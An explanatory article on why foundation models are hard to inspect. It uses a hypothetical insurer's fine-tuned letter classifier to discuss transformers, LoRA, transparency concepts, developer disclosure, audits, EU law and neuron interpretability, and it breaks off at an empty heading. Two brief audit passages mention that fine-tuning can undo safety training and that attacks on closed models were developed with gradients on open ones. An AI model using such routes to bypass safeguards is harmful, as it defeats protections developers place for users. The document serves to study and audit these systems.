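# Why pre-trained foundation models are hard to inspect, and what practitioners do about it when adapting them

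## Foundation models, fine-tuning and what inspection means

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that its developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* for systems such as the language models BERT and GPT-3. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished on its own and serves as the common basis for many task-specific models. They also wrote that nobody fully understood the quality of that foundation. A foundation model's abilities come from training rather than from engineers writing them in piece by piece, and Bommasani and colleagues give this as the reason the models are hard to understand.

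The people who adapt a foundation model are often not the people who built it. A hypothetical insurer, for example, receives a million claim letters a year, of which about 50,000 are urgent (from a family without heating, say) and the rest are routine. It picks an open-weight language model, meaning that anyone can download the model's 8 billion learned numbers, and trains it further on old letters that its staff have already labelled. The insurer keeps 2,000 labelled letters out of this training to measure the result. A hundred of these are urgent, the same proportion as in the yearly post, so each one represents 500 urgent letters that will arrive over a year. Before the model starts sorting real post, somebody at the company will reasonably ask to look inside it.

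### How the model turns a letter into a label

The insurer's model is a transformer, the type of neural network used in most current language models. Software first cuts the letter into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In a model of this size, each vector might have 4,096 entries.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, perhaps 32 of them. Each layer has two parts. Attention lets each position take in information from earlier positions, so that the vector for "burst" can pick up something from "pipe" a word before. A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector; each adds something to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update at layer ℓ, for the vector h at one position, as

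h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output.

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and writes to it, so a change in layer 3 can affect layers 4 to 32.

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the final position and multiplies it by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose the insurer's software compares only the tokens "urgent" and "routine", and their scores are 2.0 and 0.5. The probability of "urgent" is then e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^0.5), or about 0.82. The insurer needs only one token, but to write longer text, a program would sample a token from the probabilities or take the most likely one, as *Failure by Interference* (2025) describes, and then run the model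 again.

The weights, or parameters, are the learned numbers in the matrices. Training sets them, and they stay the same from letter to letter. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) puts about two-thirds of them in the feed-forward layers and the rest in attention. The activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes a particular letter, so they change with each letter. The insurer can print out every weight and activation and see every step of the calculation, which is mostly multiplication and addition, but none of the 8 billion weights is labelled with what it does.

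### Pre-training and adaptation

The weights start out as random numbers. In pre-training, the developer runs a very large amount of text through the network, which assigns a probability to each possible next token. A loss function gives a high loss when the network assigned the true next token a low probability. The training program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this process many times. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer is the token that actually comes next. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that this procedure is not mysterious, and that students often have to program it in a first machine-learning class. The paper locates the opacity in the trained network.

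Fine-tuning continues training the pre-trained model, called the base model, on a smaller set of examples from the task. The result is the tuned model. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so the insurer would have to store another 8 billion weights for each task.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W, the tuned model uses

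W′ = W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096. Training adjusts only B and A, which together hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, or 0.39% of the count in W. These are ordinary settings; *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses rank 8 and gives 4,096 as an example of a matrix dimension. B starts at zero and A at random values, so BA is zero and the tuned model starts out identical to the base model. If the insurer adapts two such matrices this way in each of 32 layers, it trains about 4.2 million numbers, roughly 0.05% of the model.

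Prompting changes only the model's activations and leaves all its weights as they are. The insurer would put an instruction, and maybe a few labelled examples, in front of each letter and rely on the base model to continue the pattern. Bommasani and colleagues note that nobody had specifically trained GPT-3 to be adaptable in this way, or expected that it would be.

The 0.39% figure is the share of numbers that training was free to choose, not a measure of how much LoRA changes the model. The product BA is a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so practically every entry of W′ can differ from its counterpart in W. The rank restricts the kind of change, because the addition can respond to at most eight directions in its input and write to at most eight in its output. But it doesn't limit the size of the change, and the addition acts on every token, with later layers working on the altered stream. In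 the extreme case, changing a single number by adding a large constant to the score for "urgent" makes the model mark all million letters urgent.

The experiments in the LoRA paper fit this. For a version of RoBERTa, an older language model with 125 million parameters, Hu and colleagues trained 0.3 million numbers and got an average of 87.2 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Full fine-tuning had scored 86.4 in earlier work by other researchers, so LoRA's small lead should not count for much. The more important result is that the scores are close even though LoRA trained about a four-hundredth as many numbers. On GPT-3, whose matrices are 12,288 wide, Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough. These tests measure only the change the trainers wanted, and tuning can also cause unintended changes.

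### Three things an inspector might want to know

"Inspecting the model" could mean finding out what it computes in general. The result would be a description of how the model gets from letters to labels, and it would be much shorter than the weights. For example, it might be that the labels depend on injuries and deadlines but not on the sender's spelling.

Inspection could also mean finding out why the model produced a particular output. For example, a customer whose letter about a flooded kitchen sat in the routine pile for three weeks wants to know why the model labelled it routine.

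Inspection could also mean finding out what the model will do on inputs that nobody has tried. Next winter may bring a kind of storm damage that is not in the old files, and the claims manager would like to know how the model will treat letters about it before they arrive.

Anyone who knows a short enough rule can work out both how it produced an output and whether a different input would have changed that output. A complete record of how a network produced one output does not show how it would respond to other inputs. The insurer can record every activation for the flooded-kitchen letter and still not know whether "soaked" in place of "flooded" would have changed the result. It can run that variant too, but it will have the same problem with the next one. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, makes this point about computer systems generally. Tracing one path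 from input to output is not enough to understand the whole program, since even a very obscure program may have a few easy paths, such as one that immediately prints an error message.

Testing the model on the 2,000 held-out letters, by contrast, gives the insurer evidence about how well it will sort next week's post, provided that post resembles them, but hardly any about why it sorts as it does.

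### What "opaque" means

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine 'Thinks'* separates three reasons why a person may be unable to understand an algorithm's results. The owner may keep the algorithm secret. The person may lack the technical training to read it. Or the system may work at a scale and in a way that does not fit human reasoning, so that even an expert with full access cannot understand the results. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Disclosure removes secrecy, and the insurer can hire engineers if it lacks expertise. The insurer already has the weights, though it may not know what text the developer trained the model on. The third reason, intrinsic opacity, is the difficulty that remains once the developer has published everything and competent people are reading it.

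In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) divides interpretability into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and after-the-fact explanation, which gives information about a prediction without necessarily showing the mechanism. He describes three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. It has algorithmic transparency if people understand the training method well enough to prove things about it, such as that it will always converge to a unique solution.

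That last sense is compatible with the remark that students can program the training procedure. Stein and Raidl (2026) argue in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that one can know the rule for updating the weights without understanding the course the weights take under it, much as a physicist can know the equations for a complex natural system without being able to say where it will end up. They trace this to training's dependence on the random starting weights, to feedback between successive updates and to sensitivity to the training data. In the insurer's case, two LoRA runs on the same letters with different random values in A will generally end with different numbers.

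After-the-fact explanations include highlighting the words that most affected a score, or having a second model write out a reason. Each explanation covers only one output, and Lipton warns that it may mislead even about that output. Highlighting describes the model's behaviour only very close to the input; for an image, moving one pixel can produce quite different highlighting. A written reason may be plausible but have little to do with how the model reached its output. Lipton compares this to college admissions, where talk of "leadership" has disguised racial or gender discrimination.

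Creel sets aside opacity caused by secrecy or lack of expertise and distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a system carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened on one occasion, with the actual hardware and data. She argues that having one does not guarantee another. On balloon-borne telescopes, for example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the equipment and corrupt the data, and reading the algorithm or the code will not reveal this.

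To judge these definitions, suppose the insurer could sort its letters with 20 hand-written rules (such as "if the letter mentions an injury, mark it urgent"), a hand-written program of 300,000 readable lines, or its tuned network.

| | 20-rule list | Long readable program | Tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatable | Yes, in minutes | Some paths; not the whole | No |
| Decomposable | Yes, if the conditions are plain | Mostly | Not weight by weight |
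| Algorithmic transparency | No training involved | No training involved | Update rule known, its course not |
| Functional transparency | Yes | Often, until patches pile up | No |
| Structural transparency | Yes | With a good map of the code | Disputed |
| Run transparency | Yes, with the letter on file | Yes, with logs | Yes, number by number |

The list is easy to inspect because it is short. Lipton observes that an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Even a list of 20 rules would not help much if one of them read "if the risk score exceeds 0.7" and nobody could say where the score came from.

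A program can have readable parts and still be hard to understand as a whole. Creel describes climate models that accumulate kludges, which are local fixes that make the code run but have no theoretical motivation. Eventually the program may no longer carry out the algorithm described on paper. She also reports that scientists on the Dark Energy Survey implemented the same model in two standard cosmology packages and, by comparing the results, found coding errors that other cosmologists had not known about. Still, the parts of such a program have names and purposes, and an engineer can test and repair them one at a time.

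The code that runs a transformer is short, and the network's behavior depends mostly on its weights. A person doing one multiplication a second would need about 250 years to process a single token. Every step of a run can be recorded exactly, but the network's parts have no obvious purposes, and it may even represent more features than it has neurons. Nobody can state the rule that the weights implement for judging urgency.

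Accounts differ on the structural entry in the table. Creel allows that, at least for smaller networks, one can in a sense know how the algorithm is present in the code, since one can trace each neuron's response. She concludes that functional transparency is what is missing. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) holds that deep networks lack structural transparency too, because it is unclear how the weights implement whatever the network has learned. The second view seems closer to Creel's own definition, because it is hard to see how one could know how code realises an algorithm that one cannot name.

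Tan and Liu (2025), in *Intrinsic Barriers to Explaining Deep Foundation Models*, go further and argue that better tools will not remove the difficulty, because of the models' scale, their sensitivity to small changes and the impossibility of tracing behaviour back to particular training data. Their position paper reports no experiments of its own, and the argument from scale looks weaker than they make it. Nobody can track every molecule in a gas, yet temperature and pressure describe it well enough for most purposes. Similarly, nobody can read 8 billion weights one by one, but a much shorter description of how the network sorts claim letters might still be accurate enough for the insurer to rely on.

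## What developers do not disclose

The developer of the insurer's model knows which websites the training text came from, how it filtered that text and what its tests found before release, but the insurer does not. This kind of opacity comes from withheld information, and the developer could end it by publishing that information. Unless it does, how much an outsider can find out depends on the access the developer gives.

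### Four levels of access

The insurer downloaded its model's weights. It could instead have sent its letters to a model on a developer's servers and received text back. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model. The customer uploads labelled letters, the developer trains the model on its own machines, and the customer can query the tuned model without seeing its weights. A few developers are more open and publish their training data and code along with the weights.

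| Check | Text interface | Hosted fine-tuning | Open weights | Weights, data and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run held-out letters; change a word and rerun | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| See how further training changes the outputs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Record activations and compute gradients | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Subtract the base weights from the tuned weights | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Search the training text | No | No | No | Yes |
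| Repeat the pre-training without some of the text | No | No | No | Yes, at great cost |

With a text interface, the insurer can count how many urgent letters the model misses. Some interfaces also return token probabilities, so staff could reread the letters where "urgent" got 0.51 and leave those where it got 0.97. But the insurer cannot tell whether an answer came from the network or from a filter around it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) lists this as one of the limits of seeing only outputs. The developer may also replace a hosted model without telling anyone.

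Hosted fine-tuning lets the insurer look for abilities the model has but does not normally show. Developers often train a model to stop producing harmful material, but Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples undid almost all of that training. The insurer still sees only outputs, and may not know whether the fine-tuning used LoRA or changed every weight.

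Open weights let the insurer compute gradients, which estimate how much the score for "urgent" would change if each input number changed slightly. A single backward pass gives these estimates for the whole letter. Someone with only a text interface would have to delete the words one at a time, which takes 400 runs for a 400-word letter. The estimates are accurate only for small changes, but they are useful when searching for letters that make the model fail.

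If the insurer also has the training data, it can check for contamination, where copies of its held-out letters in the pre-training text would inflate its test results. Casper and colleagues call access to data, code, documentation and the developer's internal test results "outside-the-box" access. A developer can grant this access separately, for example by showing an auditor the training records but not the weights.

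### How much developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model (such as data, labour and computing power), 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use afterwards. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public information. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores.

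The average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

The average a year earlier was 58, but much of the drop may come from a harder test. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the list of companies changed too. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* gives this caution but still describes the fall in some companies' scores, such as Meta's from 60 to 31, as a loss of transparency. Some evidence of decline does not depend on the scoring. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. According to the index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before.

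Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and its mix of languages and subjects. They earned 15% of the available points for this, compared with 25% for data on how people use the models and 26% for computing power. Twelve of the 13 companies published results of capability tests, but only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. If the insurer chose its model by comparing published scores, it could not tell how much of any score came from questions in the model's training data.

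Companies that release a model's weights may disclose little else about it. Among the five companies with open-weight flagship models, IBM scored 95 and AI21 Labs 66, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba scored 32, 31 and 26. Those three each earned only one of the five points for data properties, for stating the size of the data. An insurer using one of their models would know roughly how much text the model was trained on, but not what share of that text was in English or related to insurance.

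### Whether seeing the outputs is enough

Casper and colleagues reported in early 2024 that, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading closed models had mostly had access only to outputs. They argue that a rigorous audit needs more. An auditor can prove that a failure exists by finding an input that causes it, but without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can rule out others. The findings also depend on which inputs the auditor tried. A developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

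The case for giving auditors access to a model's internals is strongest when they are looking for failures. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, by using gradients to develop an attack on an open model and then trying it on the closed one.

The case for reading the model's internals is less secure. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who suspects that a model tailors its answers to the user's politics. They argue that if no classifier could recover the user's politics from the model's activations, this would be better evidence against the suspicion than any number of innocent-looking answers. That seems right, but an auditor can try only some classifiers, and the activations might encode the information in a form that those classifiers can't detect.

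*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to output-only audits. It argues that an informative audit requires at least the ability to query the system, because queries provide concrete evidence about the actual system, and that this access carries less risk than stronger forms. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, since query access can be necessary without being sufficient. The paper also describes the results as guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice, which can only be true for the inputs the auditor tried and while the system stays the same.

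Developers have several reasons to refuse further access. Weights or methods might leak to competitors, or to people who would misuse them. An audit might also uncover poor performance or careless risk management, which could damage the developer's reputation or expose it to legal claims. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data. Some companies also train on their customers' conversations and could not publish that text without violating the privacy of the people in it.

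Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard against leaks. A developer could run the auditor's analyses on its own servers and return only the results. It could let auditors work in a secure room on site, much as nuclear facilities admit international inspectors. Or it could rely on the confidentiality and conflict-of-interest rules that already bind financial auditors. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some internal measurements would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, and that designing an interface that is both flexible and secure is an unsolved research problem.

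These safeguards protect against leaks much better than against liability. A secure room keeps an auditor from taking the weights, but the auditor could still notice that the training data includes pirated books. A developer that fears such a discovery will still want to refuse access, and Casper and colleagues expect developers to keep limiting access unless the law requires otherwise. The safeguards also serve auditors rather than ordinary customers, so the insurer would at best see the auditor's report.

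### Knowledge spread along a supply chain

Even a developer that wanted to publish everything might not have all the facts. A company that trains its model on rented machines may have to ask their owner how much energy the machines used. Wan and colleagues therefore award the point if the developer says that it lacks a fact and names the company that has it. IBM and Writer also say that the businesses using their models do not tell them how much they use the models or for what.

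*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) represents an AI supply chain as a graph, with a point for each model or dataset and an arrow from it to anything made with it. A company usually knows which components it used directly, and perhaps which components those were made from. Further back, components may be connected in ways the company cannot see.

For example, suppose the insurer buys extra labelled letters from a data vendor, which collected them from a public complaints website that the model's developer had already used in pre-training. The tuned model might be overconfident about letters like these because it was trained on them twice. The overlap would go unnoticed even if everyone answered questions about their own part honestly, because the developer knows which websites it used, the vendor knows where its letters came from, and only the insurer knows that it combined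 the two.

This is hard to work out from the finished model. Hopkins and colleagues compare the model to a blended soup, whose ingredients can no longer be separated, unlike Lego bricks, which stay the same when taken apart.

Limited access to models also makes explanations less accurate. In an example from Hopkins and colleagues, a hiring tool uses one company's software to extract text from a CV and another's to rate the candidate, and a third company makes the recommendation. The third company cannot probe its suppliers' models freely, so it has to build its explanation from theirs. The researchers show that such explanations become less accurate as the chain of companies gets longer or wider. Publication would help only if every company in the chain published and somebody combined the information.

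### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some of this disclosure. Under Article 53, the provider of a "general-purpose AI model", which is roughly the Act's term for a foundation model, must give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for those companies to meet their own duties under the Act. It covers the model's intended tasks, its architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum size of its inputs, and the type and origin of its training data. The provider can withhold trade secrets and does not have to share the weights or the training text.

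A provider is exempt from supplying this documentation if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, architecture and information on use, unless the Act classes the model as a systemic risk. The insurer may therefore have a right to less documentation about an open model than about a closed one.

All providers, including those covered by the exception, must publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's template requires them to describe the main datasets and the most heavily used web domains, which reveals far less than the text itself would. Wan and colleagues expect the summaries to improve disclosure in an area where companies score badly. They report that the duties apply from 2 August 2025 and the penalties from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

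Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Its duties as a provider then cover only the modification.

The insurer is far below this threshold. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so if the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, the insurer would have to train it on more than 5 trillion to reach it. At 400 tokens a letter, that is 12.5 billion letters, or 12,500 years of the insurer's post. If the insurer cannot find out or estimate the developer's original compute, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations, which would still allow about 1.7 billion letters. Separate rules apply to anyone who uses an AI system for a high-risk purpose, however little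 computing power they use.

### A model with nothing withheld

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, publishes the weights, training text, training code and intermediate versions of its OLMo language models. The transparency index does not score these models because it covers only companies. Some OLMo models have about 7 billion parameters, so the insurer could have chosen one close in size to its own.

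The insurer could then have searched the model's training text, which it cannot do now, to check for its held-out letters or count the documents that mention burst pipes. It could also have used the institute's OLMoTrace tool, which finds word-for-word matches between a passage the model has written and the training text.

Suppose the insurer found 40,000 documents about burst pipes in the pre-training data. It would know that the model had plenty of text on the subject to learn from, but not whether any of it affected how the model labels a letter. To find out, the insurer could remove those documents, repeat the pre-training and the tuning, and compare the labels. In its disclosures to the index, IBM put the cost of the final pre-training run of an 8-billion-parameter model at $2 million. Testing a different set of documents would require another run.

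It would still not know how the network turns a letter into a label. OLMo's weights are as unlabelled as any other model's. Casper and colleagues report that researchers have thoroughly explained how networks carry out some simple tasks, but that doing the same for whole large models is an open problem. Publishing the training data does not solve it. None of the index's 100 indicators covers whether anyone can explain how the model reaches its outputs, so a company could score 100 with a model that nobody understands. The Allen Institute cannot publish a description of OLMo's full computation because nobody has worked one out yet.

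## Why a network's neurons and weights are hard to read

Training adjusts a network's weights only to lower the loss, so a weight need not have a purpose that a person could state. An engineer writing a letter-sorting program by hand would give a variable a descriptive name, such as "days without heating", but a training program stores only a number, such as 0.013. Anyone who wants to know what that number does has to work it out by watching the network run.

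A weight is rarely worth studying alone because it multiplies one of a vector's 4,096 entries, which are also unlabeled. Most attempts to read a network therefore start with its neurons.

### What a neuron computes

Neurons are the units of the feed-forward network in each layer. A neuron takes in the vector at one position, computes a single number (its activation), and adds that multiple of a fixed output vector to the residual stream. In most current language models, the neuron first calculates two weighted sums of the vector's entries, a gate value g and an "up" value u, and combines them as

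a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g)).

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones nearly to zero. If the gate g is 3 and u is 2, the activation is 5.7. If u is −2 instead, the activation is −5.7, and the neuron subtracts its output vector instead of adding it. If g is −3, the same two values of u give activations of only −0.28 and 0.28. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), which describes a tool for examining such neurons, points out that these four combinations of signs can have quite different functions. The positive and negative ends of a neuron's range are called its poles.

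The insurer's model might have 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in all, each with 12,288 weights. A neuron's position in its layer is arbitrary, because an engineer could swap two neurons in the same layer, along with their weights, without changing any letter's score. The sign is arbitrary too, because reversing the signs of the weights for u and the output vector swaps the two poles without changing what the model computes.

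To find out what a neuron does, researchers usually run a lot of text through the model, collect the passages where the neuron is most active, and guess what they have in common. They can then switch the neuron off and see what changes. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) calls reading neurons directly the oldest tool of interpretability and says it is appealing because researchers don't have to train a second model first and can repeat the reading on another version of the network. According to the paper, most of the field moved on because readings from one study did not carry over to the next, nobody had set a threshold for when a neuron counts as active, and one neuron could mix several meanings.

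### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known example of mixed meanings comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. For *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying its neurons and connections, and were surprised by how much they could understand. They could trace how the network builds a circle detector from curves, and a dog's head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. They called these groups of connected neurons circuits.

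One neuron, numbered 4e:55, responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated.

Polysemantic neurons would be a practical problem for the insurer. Suppose one of its model's neurons is active both on letters about burst pipes and on letters that quote song lyrics. The staff could not tell from the neuron's activity which of the two the model had detected. If they switched the neuron off to test its effect on burst-pipe letters, they would also change how the model processes letters that quote lyrics.

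### How superposition works

One explanation for polysemantic neurons, called the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting the features overlap. A feature here is a property of the input that the network's activations represent, such as "mentions a burst pipe".

Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in networks small enough to examine completely. Such a network receives a list x of feature values, compresses it into a shorter list, and tries to rebuild the original:

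x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The matrix W compresses x, and its transpose Wᵀ expands the result. The bias b is a constant added to each output, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training pushes x′ to match x.

Suppose there are five features and two dimensions. Each column of W is a vector in the plane that represents one feature. Let the five vectors have length 1 and point 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a regular pentagon. The entry of WᵀW for any two features is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 for a feature with itself, 0.31 for neighbours, and −0.81 for features 144 degrees apart. Let every bias be −0.31.

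If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, its output is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. The outputs for its two neighbours are each 0.31 − 0.31 = 0. The two features further away each get −0.81 − 0.31 = −1.12, which ReLU turns into zero. The output of 0.69 is below the true value of 1, but the network has correctly identified which of the five features is active using only two numbers.

If features 1 and 3, which are 144 degrees apart, are both active, each gets 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, so both outputs are zero. Feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, gets 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31. The network's output therefore omits both active features and includes an inactive one. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular introduction to the subject, gives an example of the same kind of error, in which a network might mistake "dog" and "heart" together for "apple".

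Two neighbouring features don't cause this problem when both are active, because both come out at 1.0 and the rest at zero. But five of the ten possible pairs are 144 degrees apart, so the scheme works well only if two features are rarely active at once.

To see how rarely, suppose each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active independently of the others. Instead of using the pentagon, the network could give two features a dimension each and output a constant guess for each of the other three. The table gives the average squared error, summed over the five outputs.

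| How often each feature is active | Pentagon | Two features kept, three guessed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs | 0.006 | 0.030 |
| 50% of inputs | 1.47 | 0.75 |

The pentagon's error is about a fifth of the alternative's when features are rare, because only 2% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. Its error is about twice the alternative's when features are common. Training for low loss would therefore favour overlapping features only if they are rarely active together. Language may well meet this condition, since few letters mention hail and few of those also mention a stolen bicycle. Real networks also have many more dimensions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.016, so each overlap causes much less interference than in the pentagon, where neighbours have a cosine of 0.31.

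The first of the two compressed numbers in this example responds to all five features, with strengths of 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. In this way superposition produces polysemantic neurons. But polysemantic neurons do not always indicate superposition, and *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against confusing the two. If a network with two neurons represented two features along perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the neurons, each neuron would respond to both features even though the network has room for both and they do not interfere with each other.

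The mathematics does not show that trained networks must mix their features, either. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that under certain assumptions, including non-negative activations and a constraint on energy, the best solution gives each neuron a single concept. The proof does not apply directly to the insurer's model, whose activations can be negative. Researchers have to examine real networks to find out whether they use superposition.

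### Why researchers turned away from neurons

Early results from language models were discouraging. Bills and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL. They scored each explanation by having a model predict the neuron's activations from the explanation alone, then comparing the predictions with the real activations. The explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%.

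Other findings suggested that neurons were the wrong unit of analysis. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) compared the most important neurons in AlexNet, an early image model, with its most important principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The principal components explained the network more completely, and people in a user study found them easier to interpret.

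Many researchers therefore stopped reading neurons directly and trained a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few features from a long learned list.

### The October 2026 challenge

Nick Cammarata helped write *Zoom In* and started the 2023 OpenAI project that produced the 1.7% figure. On 15 October 2026, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, he reversed his earlier view in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that he and others misread the evidence for superposition, and that people can understand most neurons in modern networks without training a second model.

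He now interprets neuron 4e:55 as a detector of V shapes. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that bullet-train noses and pool-table corners also activate the neuron, and that round shapes inhibit it. According to Hindustan Times, it does not fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These extra cases are better evidence than the cats and cars, because it is easy to think of something that two kinds of picture share, whereas the V-shape description could easily have failed on pool tables or dobermanns.

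Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to Head Topics, the revision makes clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share a V shape. So the disagreement is partly about whether a neuron that detects several kinds of pointed object has one meaning or several. To find out how much the neuron's response depends on shape alone, one could show the network equally pointed cats, cars and abstract drawings and compare the activations.

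The essay also reconsiders the circuit that *Zoom In* presented as an example of superposition, in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. If the network were storing the car feature there, some later neuron should recover it from the combination. Cammarata says that none does, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

He blames much of the remaining confusion in InceptionV1 on its architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained the model with the same data and size, but with architectural improvements later developed to help deep layers learn, and found that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. This result counts against the idea that a network of that size has to mix unrelated concepts to fit them all in. He also trained versions across a 300-fold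 range of sizes, and reports that the smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general, rather than neurons for arbitrary mixtures.

Cammarata proposes an alternative to superposition that he calls recursive generalization. In his account, a neuron starts by detecting one thing and during training comes to detect others, each related to what came before. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic.

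The two explanations lead to different expectations about which features share a neuron. With superposition, the grouping is largely a matter of chance, because many arrangements work almost equally well. If the insurer learned that a neuron responds to burst pipes, it would still know almost nothing about the neuron's other meanings. With recursive generalization, the other meanings should be closely related, perhaps leaking radiators or plumbers' invoices. That would make the neuron easier to understand, but it could still cause mistakes. A plumber's invoice is usually routine, but if it activates a neuron that raises the score for "urgent", the model may mislabel the letter.

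### Why 1.7% and 90% are not comparable

Cammarata estimates from a preliminary audit of Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%.

The 1.7% and 90% figures measure different things, so they don't show that the share of readable neurons rose. The 2023 figure is the share of neurons whose written explanation predicted more than half of the variance in their activations. The 2026 figure is the share of poles that appear to have one main job, a criterion a neuron can easily meet without meeting the 2023 one.

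Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on ten tokens about the *Titanic*, 2 on a thousand tokens about other voyages, and zero on the other tokens in a large sample. Its strongest activations are all about the *Titanic*, so it seems to respond mainly to that topic. But the squared activations add up to 1,000 for the *Titanic* and 4,000 for the other voyages, so the explanation "the *Titanic*" would account for only about 20% of the variance, well below the 2023 threshold. Cammarata mentions a real *Titanic* neuron that also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines, and he says that the percentage depends heavily on how far down the range of activations one looks.

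Counting poles instead of neurons also affects the result. If a neuron's positive pole responds to tornadoes and its negative pole to recipes, the neuron mixes two unrelated topics, but each pole counts as clean.

A better comparison uses the same model. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. GPT-2 XL has not changed since 2023, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools and a different standard for what counts as understood. Nobody has published a figure for how much each contributed.

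Cammarata calls the percentages a rough guide and says he kept a number in the essay because early reviewers felt lost without one. He thinks the reason things share a neuron matters more than how many there are. When he examined smaller samples more closely and considered only strong activations, he found that about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

### The companion paper

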